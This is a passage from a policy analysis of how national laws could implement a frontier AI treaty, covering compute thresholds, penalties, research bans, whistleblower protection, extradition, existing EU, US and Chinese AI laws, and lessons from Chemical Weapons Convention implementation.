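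The AI drafts contain similar language. Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and they concede that this may be too broad because it should not cover spellcheckers. Article I of their draft forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). If a parliament copied both phrases into a criminal statute, judges would probably narrow them, and nobody could predict how far. A limit in FLOP is a crude measure of danger, but it would give developers much fairer warning of what is illegal.

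Frontier developers could not rely on *Bond* as a general defence, since a training run on 100,000 chips is not a local crime. Congress should still base an AI statute on its power over interstate commerce as well as on the treaty. In *Bond*, the government had given up the commerce argument in the lower courts, and Justices Scalia and Thomas argued that a treaty alone could not give Congress the power it needed.

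### Crossing a threshold by accident

Suppose a company has a licence for a training run of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP on 2,000 H100s. On the fifth day, a fault forces its engineers to return to a saved copy and repeat eight hours of training, which adds 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. If the repeated training counts towards the total, the run is now just over the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under strict liability, the company would be guilty whatever its staff knew or intended. One good reason for this is that the company controls the software that counts the FLOP, and outsiders can rarely prove what a manager knew. Scher and colleagues also want their agreement to prevent people from creating superintelligence by accident, and a careless run could be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

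But imprisoning an engineer for a hardware fault would be unjust, and a company that expected prosecution for an honest mistake would be tempted to edit the log instead of reporting the overrun.

A sensible compromise would apply strict liability only to companies and only to administrative fines. The authority could cut the fine sharply if the company's software had stopped the run automatically and the company had reported the overrun within a day. Anyone who kept training after learning of the overrun would commit the full criminal offence.

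The company should also have to delete the model, or return to a copy saved before the run crossed the threshold. Otherwise it could pay a fine and keep the prohibited model. The OPCW kit has a comparable rule under which the state takes any chemical weapon found on its territory, whether or not it convicts anyone.

### When fines or licence loss deter better than prison

A company cannot be imprisoned, so the law has to threaten its finances or its ability to operate. A fine deters a profit-seeking company only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a developer expects to earn $2 billion from an illegal training run and thinks inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding it, the fine must exceed $10 billion. Few legislatures would set a fixed fine that high, though a fine set as a percentage of worldwide revenue could approach that amount for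 the largest firms.

Losing a licence is probably a greater threat to an established developer, which needs permission for its next model as well as its current one. But a government may not dare to close a company it regards as a national asset, so a suspension is a more credible threat. Thirty days without training would cost a developer that rents 100,000 H100s about $216 million in rent for idle chips, and a rival might overtake it in the meantime.

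Administrative penalties are also quick. A regulator can suspend a licence the same day, whereas a criminal trial may take years and end long after the model is out of date. The OPCW reported in 1998 that some parties to the CWC used administrative sanctions for minor offences and kept prison for grave ones. By then, some draft laws provided for life imprisonment for the worst violations.

Prison matters most for people who have no licence to lose. A group might set up a company for a single illegal training run and leave it bankrupt, or a founder might be too rich to care about a fine. Personal liability is also the main deterrent for state laboratories, because a fine would only move money from one part of the government to another. The threat would still be weak if prosecutors answered to the minister who ordered the run.

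### Banning research

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It covers training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body classes each topic as either banned or controlled, and governments monitor controlled research. Parties may not fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research. Under Article IX, each party must impose penalties that are proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter.

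The earlier version, Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was much broader. It restricted any improvement in how efficiently frontier models are developed or used, and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The later draft exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities.

Even the narrower version is too vague for a criminal law. A researcher often cannot know whether a method will cut costs "dramatically" until the experiment is over. The technical body can also move the boundary, and most legal systems forbid punishing conduct that was lawful when it took place. A published list of banned methods would give fair warning, but evaders would also learn from it which methods were worth trying.

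Private rulings would reduce uncertainty about which research is banned. Article VIII already lets researchers ask the technical body where the boundary lies. National law could set a deadline for the answer and bar prosecution of anyone who relied on it. Article IX requires secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, and a researcher who used them promptly should be immune from prosecution.

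The threat to academic freedom is harder to remove. A ban on teaching could reach a lecturer whose course included a method that had been in textbooks for years, so the statute should exempt material that was public before the method was listed. Article IX also allows officials to interview people in neighbouring fields and check where they work. Under Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, officials could also monitor their whereabouts. This is heavy surveillance of people not suspected of a crime, and it could drive good scientists out of lawful research. Scher and colleagues mention a gentler precedent, a centre established in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

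In the United States, a ban on publication would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, District Judge Warren (1979) barred a political magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. A freelance writer had put the article together, but the Atomic Energy Act still forbade disclosing such data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren held that the statute was not too vague. He accepted that wrongly barring publication would seriously damage press freedom, but he saw a "disparity of risk" because wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

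Supporters of a research ban could make the same argument about human extinction. But the order was only preliminary and came from a single trial judge. The Progressive asked an appeals court to strike down the secrecy provisions as too broad and vague. After a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

The evidence of harm was also more specific than it would usually be for AI. Warren had the finished article, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that it described design concepts missing from the public literature. A court would have far more trouble predicting the harm from a paper on training methods. On the other hand, anyone with enough chips could use a new training method at once, while building a hydrogen bomb, as Warren noted, takes a large industry as well as knowledge.

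American courts would probably accept a ban on running certain experiments more readily than a ban on writing about them. Drafters could start by banning experiments that use more than a modest amount of computation, and forbid publication only of a short list of methods whose effect experts had already measured.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on computation cannot last without it. As training methods improve, inspectors must monitor ever smaller clusters, until ordinary home computers can train dangerous AI. Governments might be unable to monitor home computers, and the drafters think it would be wrong to try. A sudden breakthrough could make this happen sooner, with little warning.

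This is a good argument for slowing research, even with an imperfect ban. If the ban cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, an ability now at the ban threshold would take more than 11 years to fall to the oversight threshold, instead of just over four. The ban would still need precise wording, because a law that frightened scientists away from harmless work would lose the support it needed to last that long.

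### Protecting people who report violations

Engineers will often know about an illegal run before inspectors do. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids retaliation against good-faith reports through dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits, prosecution or visa cancellation. It protects contractors, suppliers and relatives as well as employees. Miotti and Wasil require only "appropriate protections", which a state could satisfy by doing very little.

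National law has to turn these promises into rights that a court can enforce. The employer should have to prove that it dismissed an engineer for some other reason, because the employer holds the records. Engineers who make an honest and reasonable mistake should keep their protection, since most see only part of a project. Foreign staff also need permission to stay in the country while the authority investigates, or a company could silence them by ending the job their visa depends on.

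The statute must also ensure that whistleblowers aren't prosecuted under its other offences. The OPCW kit makes it a crime to disclose confidential information but allows disclosure to enforce the law or deal with a public emergency. That would cover a report to the national authority, though probably not most reports to a newspaper. Under a research ban, an engineer who attached the code for a banned method to a complaint might be guilty of sharing it, so the law needs an explicit exception.

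Some of the best witnesses to a banned training run will be people who took part in it. Competition authorities often give immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. An AI law could do the same for the first participant to report a run, unless that person ordered it. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to report suspected violations, which could force managers to incriminate themselves. A state could keep that duty if it barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who made it.

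### Extradition and evidence

A suspect may leave the country before the police arrive. States usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so small differences in how they define the crime can block extradition. In the earlier example of a run on 500 H100s, Norway counted 6 × 10²³ FLOP and Canada counted 3 × 10²³. If both states required a licence above 5 × 10²³, the run would be a crime only in Norway, and Canada could refuse to hand over the developer. The counting rule therefore has to be the same in every state, though penalties can differ.

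Penalties should not differ too much between parties. The OPCW warned that penalties outside the range used by other parties could obstruct legal assistance, and many states refuse to extradite anyone who might face execution. International law imposes no general duty to extradite, but a state that refuses should bring the suspect before its own courts, and an AI treaty should make that binding. The treaty could also serve as the legal basis for extradition between parties that have no extradition treaty, an option that a 1998 UN convention on terrorist bombings gives its parties.

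A state may find it harder to obtain evidence from abroad than to get custody of the suspect. Without a treaty on legal assistance, requests go through diplomats, who are slow and cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over logs. The OPCW found that cooperation was even weaker in administrative cases, and that the Hague convention on taking evidence abroad did not apply to them. A state that relied on administrative fines could therefore struggle to get a foreign data centre's records. Drafters should extend the duty to assist to administrative cases and authorise courts to deal with each other directly. They should also leave out the usual exception for military offences, because it would protect the laboratories that other parties trust least.

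Scher and colleagues suggest that parties might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This would show how seriously they took the offence, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, so national courts would still have to try most cases.

Governments could also use extradition to retaliate against whistleblowers, for example by accusing an engineer who had fled abroad of stealing secrets or sharing banned research. States can already refuse a request if they have substantial grounds to believe that its purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but exposing a secret training run may not count as expressing a political opinion. The treaty should forbid extradition for making a protected report.

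## Fitting the treaty duties onto existing frontier AI laws

A legislator can compare a treaty with current law by asking, for each duty, who already has to perform it, for which models, and what happens to a company that refuses. For frontier AI, this comparison shows large gaps. No law in the European Union, the United States or China requires a licence to begin a training run.

| Duty | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | US federal practice | China |
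|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | None | None | None; large developers file an ownership statement | None | No statute; informal clearance of some releases | Assessment and filing before public launch |
| Advance notice of a run | Within two weeks of knowing it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None | None | None |
| Facility register | Energy use only | None | None | None | None | None in the AI rules |
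| Inspection access | To the model and its code | None | None | Private auditors only | If the developer agrees | Regulators may inspect services |
| Power to stop | Can restrict or recall a model on the market | None | None | None | Export controls on foreigners' access | Can suspend a service |
| Criminal ban on training | None | None | None | None | None | None |

Most of the entries concern models that a company has released or is about to release. The treaty proposals mainly concern training and hardware, so even a country with a strict AI law would need a new statute.

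### Notice and transparency in Europe

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and to smaller ones that the European Commission designates. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. Developers plan their computation in advance, so this notice can arrive before training starts, but they do not have to wait for an answer.

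The Commission can demand documents, test a model and examine its source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not let it enter a data centre and halt a training run. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a company that kept a model purely for its own research could argue that the Act never applied.

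The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left in place the 10²⁵ threshold and the duties on the largest models, which are the parts of the Act closest to a frontier treaty.

### Notice and transparency in the American states

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that rely on a published safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that lawmakers dropped stricter ideas. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes this requirement.

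The table compares the size thresholds and penalties of three laws with those of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

| | Training compute | Company size | Main penalty | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year for the main duties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
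| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Three tiers, by revenue and spending | $1 million per violation per day | Mostly a year after enactment |

These thresholds cover few models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers often keep their compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher. The MIRI drafts would require approval starting at 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the American threshold.

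Illinois goes furthest in checking developers, by requiring them to hire independent auditors. New York and California only require them to disclose whether they used outside assessors. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California and Illinois usually give them 15 days. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. A company that met a one-day treaty deadline would also meet these state deadlines, so the treaty would override few of them in practice.

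### The amendments that would create a licence

A single clause can change a duty to notify into a duty to obtain permission: "No person shall begin a covered training run until the authority has granted a licence." The authority then needs criteria, staff and a power to refuse.

| Law | What a legislator could build on | What would make it a licence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission | A ban on starting before approval; an end to the research exemption for covered runs |
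| State laws | The published safety framework | Filing before training, and an agency that can reject the framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration of large developers | A power to refuse or cancel registration, and approval of each run |
| China's rules | Assessment before public launch | Assessment before training, including for models the company will not release |

The Commission can change the EU threshold on its own, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Removing the research exemption would require full legislation. It would probably be the most contested change, because the exemption protects universities as well as frontier developers. Legislators could limit the opposition by removing the exemption only for training runs above the treaty's oversight threshold.

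A facility register would need new provisions almost everywhere. EU energy law already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their size and energy use. That threshold is enough power for roughly 400 H100s, far above MIRI's limit of 16, and the reports do not list the chips. They would still give officials a starting list of buildings, although the rules exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

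The EU also cannot imprison anyone. It can require member states to create criminal offences, but only in areas that its own treaties allow, and national courts try the cases. A criminal ban on training would therefore involve 27 national laws, even if the EU issued the licence.

### China's control of public services

China comes closest to licensing releases. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators. In practice, companies wait for official clearance before launching a chatbot. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a government veto over which AI products citizens may use.

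That description fits public chatbots but not training. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very large model for its own use without this process. The assessment also focuses on content, including political content. To meet a treaty's minimum criteria, China would have to add tests for dangerous abilities and security, and apply them before training. It already has officials who handle applications and companies used to waiting for their decisions, which most countries lack.

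### The June 2026 measures in the United States

The United States had a version of advance notice until January 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president could revoke any other duty that rests only on an executive order just as quickly.

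On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It directs security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners received it (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

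Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to exclude foreigners. The government first allowed Mythos back for a small group of approved cyber defenders, and both models returned on 1 July.

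On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that officials had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The company added that such vetting should not become the long-term norm.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers outside the process therefore cannot tell what the framework requires.

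### Why analysts call this licensing

Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argues that companies could not realistically release a leading model without the government's consent, whatever the order called the process. It treats the GPT-5.6 episode as settling whether officials had singled out Anthropic or were setting policy for the whole industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and calls the result an involuntary preapproval regime.

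Reddy explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without any change in its text. The benchmark is secret, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the partners who get early access, which makes participation commercially valuable. A developer could still refuse, but after 12 June it would have to consider that the government might restrict its model anyway.

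The label is fair for releases but much less accurate for training, because neither company needed permission to build its model. Export controls would also be a poor tool for a treaty's training duties. They could keep foreign engineers away from a project, which would disrupt most frontier developers, but a team of American citizens could train a model on American chips without exporting anything.

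The June measures also lack most of what makes a licence useful to other countries. A foreign government cannot read the criteria or a reasoned decision, so it cannot judge whether the United States treats its own companies strictly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the action against Anthropic as arbitrary and after the fact, and suggested that an existing feud over military use of the company's models may have motivated it. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would make such suspicions easier to test.

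### The FRONTIER Act's private assessors

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would license the organisations that assess developers but only require developers to register. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on each model it releases and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

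The assessor would work in the following way:

1. It applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who checks its methods and its independence from the industry.
2. The developer chooses a licensed assessor and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the assessor sends its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
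4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
5. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Someone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. This is the closest provision in any of these texts to a criminal ban, though it applies only after the government has named the developer and the model.

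King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards to specialists who can revise them as AI changes, and expects assessors to compete on expertise and reputation. Competition could equally reward leniency, because developers choose and pay their assessors. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of an assessor whose approved models proved unsafe, but the harm might already have happened by then. Assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

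*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the government should provide the assessments at first because no independent private market exists yet. The bill's timetable supports that concern. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the rules for assessors would be due in late August. If the first assessor able to take on a client got its licence in January 2028, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to hire one. That would be too late for a treaty that required declarations within 120 days.

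The bill's registration rule is the easiest part to adapt. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has paid a fee and filed a current statement of its ownership and contacts. The Under Secretary cannot reject a company on safety grounds, so the rule creates a register, not a licence. The penalty is also tiny. A developer that ignored the rule during a 12-day run on 100,000 rented H100s would pay about $86 million in rent and owe $120,000 in fines.

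Three other provisions would need changes before the bill could carry out a treaty:

- The Under Secretary may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. At the slower rate of progress, the same ability would need only a tenth of the computation after just over two years. King wants the threshold to move in both directions.
- A company must pass both the revenue and the spending tests to count as large or very large. One that spent $20 billion on research before selling anything would escape registration, audits and assessment. King would make either test sufficient for the top tier, and a treaty statute should do the same for registration.
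- The Secretary may stop a run only because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Crossing a treaty's ban threshold, or training without a licence, would have to become a separate ground.

The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make the action of 12 June harder to repeat, although officials might try to justify a restriction on other grounds. It could also obstruct a treaty. If an international body ordered a pause because a model seemed dangerous, an American official could enforce the order only through this procedure, unless the statute implementing the treaty expressly referred to the procedure and created a separate one.

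Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It is still a proposal in December 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January. A separate Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, as Stan reported in September.

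### Three routes to joining a treaty

The United States can join an international agreement through the Senate, through both houses of Congress or by the president's decision alone.

| Route | Approval needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | The strongest sign of lasting support | 34 senators can block it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | One bill can approve the agreement and change the law | The House can block it too |
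| Executive agreement | The president alone | Speed | It cannot create new crimes or licences |

Arms control treaties have usually gone through the Senate. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, seven more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Two years later, the treaty banning all nuclear tests failed by 48 votes to 51. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers from January. A treaty would still need many Republican votes to pass the Senate.

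A congressional-executive agreement looks like the better choice for licensing. The United States has often used this route for trade, and the 2020 law approving its agreement with Canada and Mexico also made the changes to American law needed to carry it out. An AI bill could likewise approve the agreement and create a licensing authority, so the country would not join before it had one. A 1961 arms-control statute provides some support for this route even if the agreement restricts military AI, because it allows the government to accept militarily significant limits on its armaments only by treaty or with further legislation from Congress.

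Senators might object that such an agreement bypasses their two-thirds vote. A president who wanted the agreement to outlast the next election would still have reason to seek broad support, because a later president might try to withdraw from either kind of agreement.

An executive agreement could start sooner and cover federal laboratories, shared research and the exchange of information that companies volunteer. The government already has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS. But an executive agreement could not make those companies accept foreign inspectors. Writing about the June order, Just Security pointed out that the administration would need existing statutory authority or a new law to impose mandatory licensing, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without either.

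Even a treaty approved by the Senate would need a statute to implement it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an international court's ruling did not bind Texas, although the United States had a treaty duty to comply. The treaties did not take effect as domestic law by themselves, and President Bush could not give them that effect with a memorandum. Congress also has to fund inspectors and define the crimes. The safest order is for Congress to pass the statute before the president ratifies the agreement, or to include it in the bill that approves the agreement.

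### Conflicts between state and federal rules

A licensing statute passed by Congress would override any state law that conflicts with it. The harder choice for Congress is whether to displace, or "preempt", state laws that only add to the statute.

Obernolte's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), noted that the draft's wording could have covered all three state frontier laws. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but it would still prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for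 catastrophic risks.

The word "new" could cause disputes over which state laws the clause covers. King reads it as applying to new state laws, which might leave California's existing duties in force. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and a developer could argue that this includes existing duties, since every duty was new when the state created it. Congress should name the state laws it means to replace.

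The White House has a stronger case for one national rule for training than for AI in general. It argues that US states should not regulate AI development because of its consequences for foreign policy and security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under a treaty, other governments would hold the United States responsible for every licence. If California approved a training run and the federal government refused it, the developer and the international body would both need to know which decision counted.

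This argument supports a single federal authority for licences, declarations and inspections, but it does not require Congress to abolish state protections for whistleblowers or state lawsuits after an accident. ARI would allow preemption only if the federal law is strong, and only for the functions that Congress takes over. Otherwise, Congress could displace the state laws years before federal officials were ready to take over.

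Until Congress acts, the administration can challenge state laws only in court. A December 2025 order created a task force to do this, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A treaty would not settle that case, because the Colorado law concerns how companies use AI and the treaty proposals mainly concern how they build it.

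### Military projects

Existing frontier AI laws mostly leave out the armed forces. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to member states, so the EU could not start licensing military laboratories just by deleting that exclusion. Both the EU and its members would probably have to join an AI treaty, and each member would have to pass its own law for military training runs.

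The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A private company that trained a large model for the Pentagon could still count as a frontier developer, but a government laboratory that trained one would probably have no duties under the bill. A statute implementing the treaty should name federal agencies, because American courts presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the federal government.

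Congress would also have to decide who licenses the military. Under American nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power plants, while the navy and the Energy Department oversee the reactors in navy ships through their own joint programme. If Congress followed this model for AI, the officials who wanted a military training run could also be the ones who approved it. A security-cleared branch of the civilian authority would be more independent, and it could file the shortened declarations for military sites.

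Fines would do little to deter government agencies, but Congress controls their budgets and could forbid them to spend money on unlicensed training runs. An official who knowingly and wilfully spent it anyway could be prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending beyond what Congress has approved.

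## Getting states to pass the laws they promised

By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, a third of its 193 parties had not reported having a complete law to implement it, even though banning nerve gas costs most governments almost nothing. A frontier AI treaty would require parliaments to pass a longer and more expensive law, and to do so much sooner.

### Three duties to legislate

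Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each party to "adopt the necessary measures to implement its obligations". VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws, explains in its guide *National Implementation Measures* that a state must pass the measures, especially criminal law, and then inform the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention similarly requires parties to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons. Under Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against terrorists and other non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including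 those that never joined the weapons treaties.

| Duty | Latest official count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CWC, Article VII | 166 of 193 parties report a law, and 130 report one that covers all the minimum topics (July 2025) | What states say they have enacted |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | None | Nothing; parties can describe their laws in yearly reports, but many do not file them |
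| Resolution 1540 | 185 of 193 UN members had filed at least one report (2022) | That a government has written to the Council's committee |

The 1540 figure looks the best but is the least informative, because a state can file a report that describes hardly any laws. The committee's experts also keep a chart of each country's measures, but a filled box shows only that a law exists, not that anyone applies it.

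The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW, only a small support unit at the UN. CBW Events, which chronicles chemical and biological weapons policy, lists national implementation among seven topics before the convention's working group in August 2026, 51 years after the convention entered into force.

### What the chemical figures leave out

The CWC has the best records of the three. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) checks for seven "initial measures" that every party needs, even one with no chemical industry:

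- definitions of the convention's terms
- controls on listed chemicals, with reports on imports and exports
- the prohibitions themselves
- penalties
- application of those penalties to the state's citizens abroad
- a legal basis for detailed regulations
- a national authority

Of the 193 parties, 130 report all seven, 36 report some, and 27 have no law or have not reported one to the OPCW. More states can prosecute than have complete laws, since 150 report full penalties for breaking the convention's main prohibitions.

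These figures depend on what governments report. In 2025, 136 parties answered the OPCW's request for an update, and it generally kept the previous entry for the others. Only nine of the 27 parties without a reported law replied. Some governments told the OPCW that they did not know all of their own relevant laws, often because ministries do not inform the national authority when they change a law.

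The seven measures do not include a right of entry for inspectors. The OPCW records that separately, as a duty for states that have plants to declare, and 118 parties report a full set of access rules. A state can be among the 130 without having given inspectors any legal right to enter a building. This gap may do little harm in a country with no chemical plants, but an AI treaty should not copy it, because an undeclared data centre could be in any country.

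National laws also fall behind when the treaty changes. The new nerve agents were added to the CWC's lists in June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had applied the change in national law, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 either had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Some countries' laws refer to the convention's lists, while others copied the lists into a statute or regulation that officials now have to amend. If half the parties to an AI treaty took more than five years to adopt a lower ban threshold, the same training run would be a crime in some countries and legal in others. Statutes should therefore refer to the threshold in the treaty's annex, and the national authority should warn developers by publishing each change before it takes effect.

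None of these counts covers prosecutions, refused licences or inspections. British ministers publish a yearly report on how the law is working, most recently the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, which is a better way to judge enforcement. An AI treaty could require every party to publish how many licences it granted and refused, how many sites its officials visited and what penalties it imposed.

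### Why the laws are late

Barbados, which hosted the November 2026 summit on AI safety, had reported no law on chemical weapons by July 2025 and had never filed a report under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has fewer than 300,000 people, and a handful of officials there may have to handle dozens of treaties. Many governments give the OPCW similar explanations: staff leave and nobody follows up, an election brings in ministers who have never heard of the convention, or the country has no lawyer with the expertise to draft the bill.

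Poverty only partly explains the gaps in states' chemical weapons laws, since Iceland and San Marino are rich and still have them. The OPCW attributes the remaining gaps among Western states to their priorities. Ministers gain little from spending parliamentary time on weapons that nobody in their country makes.

Of the 27 states without a reported law, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft. But drafts can sit in a ministry for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and started again.

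Federal constitutions can be another obstacle. In Canada, a 1937 ruling prevents the federal parliament from legislating on provincial matters just to carry out a treaty. Ottawa could probably use its criminal law power to ban dangerous training, but a province might challenge a licensing system for data centres as ordinary business regulation. Federalism seems to complicate laws that carry out treaties more than it prevents them, since Canada, Australia, Germany and the United States all report complete chemical weapons laws.

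Vague duties make delay easier to excuse, because a government can argue that its existing criminal code contains the "necessary measures". The CWC's parties agreed on the present seven-item checklist only in 2013, after deciding that the earlier criteria were obsolete and ineffective. An AI treaty should include its checklist from the start.

Governments also face few consequences for delay. Under Article XII of the CWC, the conference of all the parties can suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach. In 2021 the conference used this power to take away Syria's vote, after chemical attacks and years of incomplete declarations. It has never suspended a state's rights for failing to pass a law the treaty requires.

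### The 2003 action plan

The CWC's parties made their most determined effort to close the gaps in October 2003. The OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) called on late states to name a national authority, pass the necessary laws and submit the full text by November 2005, with each state setting target dates for the steps in between. The OPCW would help any state that asked. The conference would then review the results and decide on "any appropriate measures", but the plan did not specify any penalty.

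| | October 2003 | October 2005 | 2006 | August 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the CWC | 154 | 174 | 181 | 182 |
| With a national authority | 126 (82%) | 147 (84%) | 172 (95%) | 173 (95%) |
| Reporting any measures | 94 (61%) | 105 (60%) | 112 (62%) | 120 (66%) |
| Reporting a law on all key areas | 51 (33%) | 59 (34%) | 72 (40%) | 77 (42%) |

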